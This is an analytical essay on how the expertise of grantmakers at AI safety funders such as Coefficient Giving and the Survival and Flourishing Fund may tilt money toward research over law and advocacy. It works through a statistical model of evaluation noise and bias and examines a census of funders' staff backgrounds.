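# How grantmakers' expertise shapes which fields AI safety funding supports

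## Who decides AI safety grants and how

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Philanthropists fund much of this work, and most rely on grantmakers rather than picking projects themselves. A grantmaker is anyone who finds, investigates and recommends grants for a funder, whatever their job title. Their recommendations largely determine which laboratories, think tanks, training programmes and campaign groups have money to hire.

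Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of the money it gives away comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures also come up often in debates about where the money goes. Based on estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, those four would together give less than $400 million in 2026. The usual list of these five funders omits the new OpenAI Foundation,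 which would rank second with an expected $250 million.

### The five funders

At Coefficient, salaried staff decide which grants to make. By Manifund's count, 43 of them worked on AI-focused teams at the start of November 2026. Some are program officers, grantmakers who are each responsible for one area of giving. The organisation has trusted such individuals from early on. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner explained that a generalist could learn about the cause on the job in a field with few organisations, while in more established fields Open Philanthropy tried to hire specialists who already had knowledge and contacts.

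A March 2017 update to the same post formalized this trust as the "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40 percent could be grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The remaining 10 percent had to pass only some basic checks. Toner reasoned that a small number of decision-makers can act on knowledge that a larger group would never have time to absorb. This approach therefore deliberately makes grantmaking depend a good deal on what one person knows.

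The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, had part-time managers. They spent a minority of the week on grants and the rest running organisations or doing research and policy work, the same kinds of work they wanted grantees to do. The fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Zhang (2023) reported in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the fund made about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022. A participant in that discussion estimated that a year of grantmaking on that scale took the equivalent of around 1.5 full-time jobs.

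The LTFF closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* defended the fund's part-time model, expressing doubt that full-time grantmaking suits people who need to develop deep views of a field. Its successor will instead rely on full-time staff. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduced Lowe Lundin as the full-time head and announced a plan to hire a full-time associate. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000.

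The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints recommenders, part-time evaluators who usually serve for one round, instead of keeping a standing team of program officers. Their scores help allocate the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Twelve recommenders served in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and twelve served in 2026.

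The S-Process is a simulation. Each recommender gives each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws curves for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to defer to each of them. Software then allocates the budget in small increments. Each increment goes to the recommender Tallinn's curves rank highest at that point, and then to the application that recommender's curves rank highest. An application can therefore get funding because one recommender strongly favors it, even without majority support, as long as Tallinn trusts that recommender. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

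Longview Philanthropy mainly advises very rich donors, designing their giving strategies and recommending grants, but it also runs a few pooled funds. It had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to its donor appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, has 17 staff and one grants director for AI governance, its only named AI programme. It also funds animal welfare and work on reason and democracy.

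Coefficient's 43 people, the ten in Longview's AI programme by November 2026, everyone at Macroscopic, the twelve recommenders and Lundin add up to 83. This total overcounts the people who judge proposals because it includes operations staff, but it leaves out about 40 part-time evaluators who make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quicker, smaller grants.

### From first contact to decision

Suppose that three legal scholars want $400,000 to study whether courts could hold AI developers liable for damage that autonomous software causes. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages that a typical grant passes through, but before the first stage, somebody has to know that the scholars exist. Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls. They hear of projects through contacts in the field or go looking when they have something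 specific in mind. Many have close ties to the communities they fund, which Coefficient's conflict-of-interest policy treats as both a source of useful context and a hazard. A grantmaker who reads machine-learning papers could miss scholars who publish in law reviews and know nobody in AI safety.

If an investigator gets in touch and likes what she hears, she writes a short note for her manager or another senior colleague. This stage, called "Strong Interest", is mostly a test of relevance. For instance, she may have to judge whether clearer liability rules would make a catastrophe less likely. That takes some understanding of how AI companies and courts behave, and she has to decide after only a conversation or two. Staff sometimes skip this stage, for instance when a proposal came in through an open call or when a senior grantmaker uses a small discretionary budget.

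The investigation proper usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. The investigator can judge quality by assessing the project itself, which for the liability study means following a legal argument well enough to spot a bad one. Or she can back the people and leave the details to them. Open Philanthropy found this approach largely ideal for its style of giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Backing people still takes knowledge of the field, although it looks easier for an outsider. The investigator has to tell a good legal scholar from a merely fluent one, and the signals that insiders use, such as which journals count and whose praise means something, are part of what she would need to know.

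The organisation's own checklist emphasises people and context. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) groups the questions under a grant's place in its field, the grantee's leadership, comparative advantage, size and duration, cost-effectiveness, reservations and predictions, with no separate heading for soundness of method.

Zhang thought technical depth mattered a great deal in research funding. He put a deep technical background first in his description of the ideal chair for the Long-Term Future Fund, and warned against letting non-technical people set a research agenda by default. He also ranked knowledge of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, above knowledge of biosecurity, nuclear security or forecasting, because the fund already made more grants in alignment than in other technical fields. This made sense given the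 applications the fund received, but it also meant that past grants influenced which expertise he wanted in a chair.

An investigator who doesn't know a proposal's field well can ask for advice, but none of Coefficient's five stages requires an outside opinion, so she chooses whether to seek one and from whom. Zhang listed contacts who could advise on tricky grants as a useful asset for a chair, though he thought a newcomer could build them up over time. Her choice could decide whether the liability study is funded, since a torts professor and an AI policy researcher may read the same proposal very differently.

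To defend the grant, she then expands her note and submits it to her manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. Their approval is nearly always final. An outside partner organisation still performs legal checks before paying, but more than 99.5 percent of grants that reach this point have gone through. Fewer people now approve each grant. By September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needed active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator, and staff had shortened their investigations. In one case, they approved $10 million just 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Faster decisions spare applicants a long wait but leave an investigator less time to learn an unfamiliar field. Having fewer approvers also means fewer colleagues who might know that field.

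At other funders, the scholars would face the same judgements in a different order. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications from anyone backed by a charity or company, so its grantmakers don't have to find the project themselves. The same form also requests a Speculation Grant, a faster award that one of about 40 part-time evaluators can approve. An application that wins one is guaranteed a place in the main round, where a recommender has to pick it out and argue for it to the other recommenders. The Transformative AI Fund also accepts applications at any time. At Longview, the last person to convince is often a donor, who may know less about law or AI than the adviser does. Macroscopic's staff find most of their grants through their own research and do not answer most emailed proposals.

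### Active grantmaking and choosing among applications

The legal scholars already had a plan, but grantmakers sometimes start before anyone has one. In active grantmaking, they identify a gap, sketch a project that would fill it and recruit someone to run it. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, contrasted this with "opportunistic" grantmaking, in which grantmakers respond to the applications that come in. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's work on AI governance and policy, described three routes to a grant there: proposals, which the investigator often helps to reshape; renewals for past grantees; and new organisations that staff try to create. His examples of missing projects included a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for verifying that parties keep to an agreement about AI.

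He wrote that the third route had grown because critical gaps remained and no one had sent in good applications to fill them. This route takes far more staff time per dollar, and because grantmakers were in short supply, his organisation closed one of its open calls to free up time for it.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes the opposite case, arguing that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas someone already has in mind, whereas open applications bring in projects that nobody thought to request. Both posts were partly advertisements, one for staff and one for donations, and neither compares results. Still, they describe the same mechanism. Grantmakers who go looking for projects are limited to the gaps their knowledge lets them see, while those who choose among applications at least see unfamiliar projects, but may misjudge them for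 lack of knowledge.

Open applications do not remove the limit entirely, because a fund still has to decide which fields to take applications from. According to the same launch post, the team is excluding biosecurity and nuclear work for now, unless it overlaps with AI, because they see fewer opportunities there and have limited in-house expertise.

### Discipline and type of work

A discipline here means a kind of training and its methods, such as machine learning, mathematics, law, economics, political science or psychology. Type of work means what the grant pays a person to do, such as research, advocacy, teaching or journalism. People from any of these disciplines can do any of these types of work. A lawyer can write an article on liability or lobby for a liability bill, and a computer scientist can run experiments or brief legislators.

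Funders' own categories don't separate engineers from lawyers or researchers from advocates. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen divided Open Philanthropy's grantmaking into visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards and capacity. Safeguards covered both software that detects harmful outputs and work on national policy, so a spending total for that category would not show the balance between disciplines. Single funding rounds are just as mixed. The 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund included $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto, $150,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy organisation.

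The distinction matters because the best-known public complaint about these funders is that they prefer research to political advocacy. Evidence of that preference does not by itself show that they favor some fields of training over others. A funder could turn down every lobbyist and still pay generously for research by lawyers and political scientists, or it could fund plenty of advocacy, all of it by former machine-learning engineers. The two preferences may still share a cause, since someone trained to read papers may have no standards for judging a campaign whose success depends on timing and private meetings.

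Advocacy also faces obstacles unrelated to the evaluator's expertise. The law restricts who may fund lobbying, and Coefficient Giving relies on a network of partner organisations partly so that it can support projects that involve it. *Closing the LTFF* lists work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy among the grants that most excited its author and also created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote that, over time, he had begun to adjust which grants he would consider to what the charity could handle.

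## The argument that staff expertise steers the money

Before the three legal scholars can get their $400,000, a grantmaker has to hear of them, understand their argument and want to back it. Critics of AI safety funders argue that each step is easier for applicants who share the grantmaker's background, and that these small advantages compound until the funding reflects the staff's training. The complaint about research and advocacy rests partly on a 2025 census of funders' staff, but the same reasoning could apply to machine-learning engineers and lawyers.

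### A chain that feeds itself

The argument starts with how grantmakers hear about projects. They find many through colleagues and friends, who tend to work on similar things. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that networks, location and areas of expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see. Manifund has an interest in this claim, because the post asks donors to fund regrantors, people to whom a funder gives a budget to grant at their own discretion. The claim is still hard to doubt, but the effect is hard to measure because records of rejections don't include projects that grantmakers never heard about.

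A grantmaker can judge a proposal more accurately when she knows the field. She judges proposals from other fields less accurately, which is the information gap. She may also overrate work from her own field, which is familiarity bias. The economists Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, treat both as ordinary features of science funding. In their account, expert reviewers can evaluate projects in their own area, but they tend to push for it to get more money at other fields' expense.

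Outsiders may then stop applying. Lawyers who have only seen engineers win grants might reasonably decide not to spend 20 hours on a Coefficient investigation. The funder then receives few legal proposals, and these may not include the best ones.

The last step is hiring. Funders like to recruit people whose work they know, and they know much of that work because they funded it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement under a Coefficient program officer that includes investigating grants, processing incoming proposals and writing part of a future call for applications. MATS trains AI safety researchers and is itself a Coefficient grantee. A placement is not a job, but some of the people learning to make grants are trainees of an organisation that depends on grants.

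In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that generalist roles often suit people straight out of university, citing four colleagues as examples. Another commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. That is a narrow circle, but it is weak evidence about which disciplines staff come from, because both universities teach law as well as physics.

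Whoever is hired brings her own contacts, and the process repeats. The argument doesn't need every step to be true. Even a funder whose staff were perfectly fair and accurate would lean toward engineering if nobody told them about the lawyers they could fund.

### A tilt without bias

The information gap and familiarity bias are easy to confuse because both leave the outsider without a grant. A small worked example shows how much the information gap alone can disadvantage outsiders.

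Suppose that a funder gets equal numbers of proposals from a familiar and an unfamiliar field, and that the fields are equally good. In both, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator doesn't see true quality. She forms an impression, which is true quality plus a random error, and the error is larger in the unfamiliar field. Since a noisy impression deserves less trust, she pulls it toward the average:

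expected quality = impression ÷ (1 + error²)

Here "error" means the standard deviation of the error. She funds every proposal whose expected quality exceeds 1.

If the error in the familiar field is 0.5, she divides each impression by 1.25, so a proposal must make an impression above 1.25 to get through, and 13.2 percent do. If the error in the unfamiliar field is 2, she divides by 5, so a proposal must make an impression above 5, and only 1.3 percent do. About 91 percent of her grants then go to the familiar field, although she has no preference for it and applies the same bar to every proposal.

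Strong applicants are at a disadvantage when the grantmaker doesn't know their field. Out of 1,000 proposals in each field, about 159 exceed the bar, and she funds roughly 102 of those in the familiar field and 7 in the unfamiliar one. A project of exactly average quality has a 0.6 percent chance of funding in either field, but a project with a true quality of 1.5 has a 69 percent chance in the familiar field and a 4 percent chance in the unfamiliar one. A strong applicant in the unfamiliar field still has better odds than a weak one, but far worse odds than an equally strong applicant in the familiar field, and might reasonably decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

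This argument assumes that the grantmaker knows how limited her knowledge is. An evaluator who took her impressions at face value would fund 18.6 percent of the familiar proposals and 32.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones, because large errors make many projects look better than they are. An overconfident grantmaker would therefore waste money on unfamiliar fields, and the information gap deprives those fields of funding only if she allows for her own errors.

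The result also depends on the funder's threshold. If she accepts anything with an expected quality above -1, 86.8 percent of familiar proposals pass, compared with 98.7 percent of unfamiliar ones. She then rejects a proposal only when she has convincing evidence that it is bad, and she rarely has that in a field she doesn't understand.

*Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Várdy, 2006) found the same reversal in a model of hiring. The employer has no prejudice, and minority and majority candidates are equally able, but he learns less from interviewing minority candidates because they don't share his way of speaking. Suppose he starts out thinking each candidate has an even chance of being suitable. If he must be 95 percent sure before he hires, an interview with a minority candidate will rarely raise his confidence that far, so he hires few of them. If he needs to be only 5 percent sure,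 an interview will rarely lower his confidence enough to rule a minority candidate out, and minority candidates make up a larger share of his hires than of his applicants.

AI safety funders are probably selective. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. Small first grants would probably soften the effect, because in Morgan and Várdy's model an employer becomes less picky when firing costs the employer little. A funder who can decline to renew a small grant is in much the same position, so she can take a chance on the liability study and see how it turns out.

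The problem also affects a funder who has no fixed bar and picks the best from a large pool. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, showed that when an employer judges his own group more accurately and hires the best prospect from a large pool, the top applicant is likely to share his background. Morgan and Várdy explain that this happens because his estimates are more spread out for people he understands, so the highest one usually belongs to one of them.

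Adda and Ottaviani's results are evidence against one step in the argument, that outsiders are discouraged from applying. In their model, noisier evaluation gives weaker candidates in a field a better chance, so more of them apply. The field's budget is either fixed or grows with the number of applications. They tested this on the European Research Council, which changed its budget formula after 2014 so that each panel's budget depended on its share of all applications, rather than its share within a broad domain such as the life sciences. A rise of one standard deviation in a field's evaluation noise increased its applications and its share of the budget by 0.4 standard deviations.

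The effect of noisy judging depends on how the funder divides the money. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a bar for impact, the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. If lawyers and engineers have to clear the same bar, noise in the judging puts the lawyers at a disadvantage, as in the worked example. If the funder set money aside for legal research, uncertainty about the judging might lead more lawyers to apply.

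### The same tilt from bias

If the evaluator instead judges both fields equally well, with an error of 1, she would fund 7.9 percent of the proposals in each without bias. But if she likes the kind of work she used to do and adds 0.5 to the expected quality of every familiar proposal, she funds 24.0 percent of those proposals, and the familiar field gets three quarters of the grants.

The list of grants alone would look much the same as before. Experiments on reviewers can separate the two causes, because the experimenter controls who reads which proposal. Without an experiment, the best hope is to look at how the funded projects turned out.

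The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of outcome test in the 1950s. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, he reasoned, the bank has probably demanded more of them. By the same logic, if funded legal projects do better than funded engineering projects, the lawyers have probably faced a higher bar. Here is what the test would find in the worked example:

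| Cause of the tilt | Familiar proposals funded | Unfamiliar proposals funded | Average true quality, funded familiar | Average true quality, funded unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gap | 13.2% | 1.3% | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| Familiarity bias | 24.0% | 7.9% | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Both | 28.8% | 1.3% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Information gap, with a bar of -1 | 86.8% | 98.7% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Becker's test works when the evaluator has a familiarity bias. The evaluator funds weaker familiar projects, so the funded unfamiliar ones do better on average, 1.32 against 0.92. With an information gap, funded familiar projects do better, averaging 1.45 against 1.16, because an accurate evaluator can pick out the projects that are far above the bar. A naive reading of the test would then wrongly suggest a bias against the familiar field.

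Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The average project that clears the bar may be well above it, so its quality is a poor guide to where the bar is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that this can make outcome tests misleading in practice.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proposed inferring that a group faces a higher bar only if it both gets through less often and does better afterwards. This test gives the right answer in the first two rows of the table. But their proof needs an assumption that they expect to hold when both groups are about equally hard to judge, and an information gap makes one group harder to judge. They give an example in which a lender applies one standard to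 everybody and the test still indicates discrimination, because one group is easier to assess. The same thing happens in the last row of the table, where familiar proposals pass less often and do better, so the test would indicate that the evaluator is unfair to her own field.

Both causes could easily operate at once. In the third row, the evaluator has the information gap and also adds 0.5 to familiar proposals, and the averages are close. A bonus of about 0.37 would make them equal. A funder whose legal and engineering grants did equally well could therefore have both a serious information gap and a serious bias, with their effects on the averages cancelling out.

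A better comparison would be between the projects in each field that only just got funded. If the fields differ only in how much the evaluator knows about them, these projects have an expected quality of 1 in both. With the 0.5 bonus for the familiar field, their expected quality falls to 0.5 in that field and stays at 1 in the unfamiliar one, however accurate the evaluator is in either.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, tried something similar with ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes both accepted and rejected submissions. They studied 10,416 papers with review scores near the acceptance threshold, where a senior reviewer called an area chair makes the final decision. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when an early public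 draft had revealed the authors' names, and 0.2 points when none had.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether the disadvantaged papers later did better on measures such as citations, and whether the rejected ones went on to better venues. None of 27 planned comparisons gave reliable evidence that area chairs had held any group to a higher bar. They cautioned that this does not clear the area chairs. An area chair may use a famous institution as a clue to quality, and if the clue is accurate, papers near the acceptance threshold will turn out equally well and the test will not detect the practice. A grantmaker who trusts a familiar laboratory's name could do the same. The study also concerns institutional prestige within one discipline, so its method and this limitation carry over to lawyers and engineers, but its results do not.

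AI safety funders would find the method hard to copy. They make far fewer decisions than ICLR and mostly don't publish the applications they reject. They also have no common scale for scoring both a law review article and a new way of monitoring an AI system. If the engineer who chose the grants also judges the results, any familiarity bias will affect both steps.

Coefficient might be able to measure the information gap more directly. Its investigators forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track how the forecasts turn out, so it could check whether they are less accurate for some fields than others. This check wouldn't cover projects staff never heard of, but it also wouldn't require assuming that legal and engineering grants are equally valuable.

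Without such a check, a funder could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its past grants. In the worked example, about 23 percent of the funded familiar projects truly fall below the bar, compared with 43 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Morgan and Várdy's model shows a similar pattern, with the employer firing minority candidates at a higher rate whether or not he is selective. A funder that tried a few legal projects and found that nearly half fell below the bar might decide that law has little to offer AI safety, even if the two fields were equally good.

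### Other reasons for a tilt

Donors' preferences, rather than staff expertise, might explain the tilt, since grantmakers work for donors. According to Manifund's summary, Jaan Tallinn wants the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support efforts to restrict AI, including liability laws, labelling requirements and certification of data centres. Since Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender, his preferences would pull money toward law and policy even if every recommender were an engineer.

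A funder may also have considered a field and decided against it. Coefficient turns down some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. One of its teams plans specifically for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years. A grantmaker who takes that possibility seriously could understand the liability study and still reject it because they think courts are too slow.

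Coefficient's own explanation is often that promising applications are scarce, which is also the reason Muehlhauser gave for active grantmaking. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* applies this explanation to most of the activities that would help, from policy work in neglected countries to ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis. Both examples call for skills that a machine-learning researcher wouldn't normally have, which suggests that staff can see gaps outside their own field. However, the same staff judge which applications are promising, and applicants would also be scarce if outsiders had given up or never heard of the funder.

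A shortage of staff time makes funding gaps harder to interpret, because a project without funding is not always one that a grantmaker has misjudged. When a commenter asked why several well-regarded organisations could still use millions of dollars, Muehlhauser said that his team might not have had time to look at a renewal, or that the organisation might want money from someone other than Coefficient.

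These explanations lead to different predictions when a funder's staff change but its budget doesn't, such as when a lawyer replaces an engineer and has the same amount to give.

If staff expertise steers the money, legal grants should rise at the expense of engineering grants. The legal projects the lawyer funds should also turn out better than her predecessor's if she is better at judging legal work. If she just likes legal work more, they should turn out worse on average, because she will have accepted weaker proposals.

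If donors' preferences decide which fields get funded, the mix should stay roughly the same until a donor's preferences change. If the funder's deliberate priorities decide, it should likewise stay roughly the same until those priorities change. But a funder that decides to support more legal research will often hire a lawyer to do it. The hire and the grants then come at about the same time, so it looks as if the lawyer caused the change. A replacement after an unexpected departure would be better evidence of the effect of staff expertise than a hire that was part of a new strategy.

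If good applicants are scarce, the lawyer will find as few as her predecessor did, and may have to leave money unspent or give it to engineers instead. But if she quickly finds five excellent scholars whom nobody at the funder had heard of, the shortage was at least partly due to the staff's limited contacts.

The budget has to stay fixed because extra money lowers the bar for funding, which changes the mix even if the staff stays the same. In the information-gap example, lowering the bar from 1 to 0.5 raises the funded share of familiar proposals from 13.2 to 28.8 percent, and of unfamiliar ones from 1.3 to 13.2 percent. The familiar field's advantage shrinks from about ten to one to about two to one. This makes recent years difficult to study, since the $168 million Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 is less than a fifth of what it expects to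 commit in 2026.

### Karnofsky's case for and against experts

The people who built the largest funder anticipated much of this. In 2014, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, weighed the pros and cons of hiring expert staff in GiveWell's *Expert philanthropy vs. broad philanthropy*. He was writing mostly about policy, well before AI safety became a large part of Open Philanthropy's giving.

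He thought the usual foundation model, in which each person specialises in one cause, made a lot of sense. A specialist has to get to know a field's people, organisations and literature only once, and every later grant in that field is then easier to judge. Following a grant properly also takes a lot of staff time.

But a funder that develops deep expertise can cover fewer fields, and he doubted that the depth was always worth it. A funder will never know as much about the work as the people doing it, so it may make more sense to think of the grantees as the experts. On this view, the best funder finds qualified people in an important cause, pays them and doesn't interfere. In-house expertise would partly duplicate what grantees already know, and could do harm if it led staff to push them toward the funder's own theory.

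Karnofsky admitted that picking the right grantees is harder without deep knowledge, but he questioned how much harder, since outsiders can still look at reputation and past achievements, and insiders remain very uncertain themselves. If perhaps 10 percent of grants produce 90 percent of the impact, a funder might do better by searching many fields for people who could be outstanding than by making fine distinctions between candidates in a single field. Among other approaches, he suggested finding a trusted adviser in a field and making a few grants on that person's recommendation. He cited Ed Scott, a donor who had helped build several respected organisations, including the Center for Global Development, without a staff of specialists.

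In the worked example's terms, Karnofsky was betting that specialists reduce the error only a little. Even a small reduction can matter, since cutting the error in the unfamiliar field from 2 to 1.5 would raise the share funded from 1.3 to 3.6 percent. His stronger point is that the example may be wrong about how project quality is distributed. It assumes a normal distribution, which has few extreme values. If the best projects are vastly better than the rest, an outsider might recognise some of them despite a large error.

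Two years later, he gave a reason to doubt this. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy's practice of betting on a few great successes, he argued that the best ideas are often exciting for reasons that take unusual thought and knowledge to appreciate, and that a funder with only a superficial understanding would tend to pick projects others had turned down for good reasons. If he was right, the biggest successes are the ones an outsider would miss, and reputation won't help much in finding them.

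In the same essay, Karnofsky warned about insularity in a passage that critics of AI safety funding still quote. He wrote that the people Open Philanthropy found most helpful on an issue would often be those who saw it the same way, and that this could leave staff in an intellectual bubble. Friendships made the problem worse, because the organisation looked for well-connected specialists, and some program officers were friends with many of their best potential advisers and grantees. Karnofsky himself lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving. He wrote that such cases carried "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective".

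The passage comes from a list of things Open Philanthropy had chosen not to do, including putting extremely high weight on avoiding bubbles and conflicts of interest. He reasoned that if a handful of grants produce most of the good, refusing to hear ideas from the people whose judgement he trusted most could mean missing one of those grants. Staff would disclose relationships to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and seek views from colleagues without personal ties. Even with these precautions, they would sometimes recommend a grant that their friends loved and hardly anyone else cared about.

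The warning is about friendship and shared outlook, and a lawyer and an engineer can belong to the same bubble, so it is only indirect evidence about disciplines. But it does reveal a trade-off in relying on expertise. A specialist with long experience and close ties in a field will usually judge its proposals more accurately, which narrows the information gap, but she may also favour her friends and defend her own way of working. Coefficient's current *Hits-Based Giving* page, which draws on the 2016 essay, still describes experienced specialists and their close relationships with the best-informed people in their fields, but it omits the passage about bubbles.

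## Counts of grantmakers' professional backgrounds

In mid-2025, Jason Green-Lowe quoted Karnofsky's warning about bubbles and argued that the danger had become real. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that most of the large AI safety funders had turned down. He believed these funders preferred research to political advocacy because most of their staff had been researchers. To support this, he counted the professional backgrounds of the people who evaluate grants at Open Philanthropy and the four other funders usually named alongside it.

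### How Green-Lowe classified people

He used LinkedIn profiles and the biographies on funders' websites. Where these showed who handled which grants, he focused on staff who worked on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that might control AI) and left out technical staff. Otherwise he included everyone who seemed to have a role in evaluating grants. He put the individual entries in a separate document, without names but with links to each person's biography, so readers could check his judgements. He also sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing, and several pointed out factual errors.

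Green-Lowe counted people as political advocacy experts only if they had the equivalent of several years of full-time work in politics or government after university, some of it spent directly persuading people to adopt a political position. He didn't count research on AI governance, even at a Washington think tank, because he thought that studying policy options and getting one adopted took different skills. He was similarly strict about his own record. He had degrees in political science and law and had interned for a senator, but he hired people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill and regularly followed their advice.

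Only one person clearly met the standard. Another five were borderline, with about two to four years of advocacy or an ambiguous record. Ten had incidental experience, such as internships and side projects that added up to roughly a year. The remaining 15 had backgrounds mainly in what he called academic-style research, meaning they had spent their working lives reading and writing long documents, usually abstract or exploratory ones, though not necessarily at a university. He also put a few recent graduates in this group because he thought academia had shaped most of their experience.

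Green-Lowe then converted these people into fractions of an expert. The clear case counted as one and each close call as a half. Incidental experience counted as 15 percent, because a year is less than a seventh of what a mid-career professional has. The advocacy side came to:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

On the research side, he counted the 15 in full and added the other half of each close call. He also added half for each of three people who had incidental political experience but had done a lot of research too:

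15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The two totals add up to 24, but he had classified 31 entries. By his weights, the equivalent of seven people belonged to neither group, and nothing in their careers would obviously incline them toward research or advocacy. Researchers made up 61 percent of the total and advocacy experts 16 percent.

### How far the ratio depends on the weights

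Half of the advocacy total comes from the five close calls, so the result depends heavily on how one treats them:

| Treatment of doubtful cases | Researchers | Advocacy experts | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Incidental experience counts for nothing | 19 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Close calls all count as advocates | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Close calls all count as researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 |

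Researchers outnumber advocates in every row. The two groups reach parity only if one counts every close call and every former intern as a full advocate, which gives 16 advocates to 15 researchers. The imbalance therefore holds under any reasonable reading of these careers, but its size is very uncertain.

Green-Lowe's close calls included posts that Longview was still trying to fill. Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025) advertised two roles, a generalist and a specialist in US policy. If those were two of the five close calls, leaving them out would raise the ratio to 4.5. Hiring two seasoned advocates would have lowered it to 3, and hiring two researchers would have raised it to 5. A single hiring round at one funder could therefore change the result considerably. In June 2026 Longview was recruiting one to three more policy grantmakers, according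 to Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026).

The count also misses people who keep their role private. Three of the twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round chose to stay anonymous, and Green-Lowe did not research anonymous recommenders. Including these three would lower his ratio to 2.4 if they were all advocates, or raise it to 4.4 if they were all researchers.

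A bigger problem is that he counted everyone equally, though some of these people influence far more money than others. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025, while the other four funders together gave about $126 million. The backgrounds of Coefficient Giving's staff therefore matter more than those of everyone else in the census, but in a combined ratio, a part-time recommender counts as much as one of its program officers.

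### From a ratio to a cause

Green-Lowe compared his result with his earlier estimate of the number of people working on AI governance in the United States. He had relied mainly on job titles on public websites and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which he usually described as at least three to one. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and the ten people at his own organisation. Counting those ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group he also left out, would raise the ratio from 3.6 to 4.0. His rough allowance for researchers who sometimes brief politicians brought it to about 2.8.

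He then argued that grantmaking teams with about four researchers for every advocate chose to fund about three times as many research grants as advocacy grants. But his second figure counts workers, not grants or dollars, and doesn't record who pays them. The two counts also classify people differently, one by career history and the other mostly by current job. A former Senate aide who now writes reports at a think tank could be counted as an advocacy expert in one and a researcher in the other.

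Even if both ratios are right, the makeup of the field could have shaped the makeup of funders' staff, rather than the reverse. If funders recruit from the field they support, and that field has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, their staff would have about the same mix even if nobody's background had ever affected a grant. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing several funders or following one funder over time. Green-Lowe had only one pair of ratios from one year, which is too little to establish a correlation.

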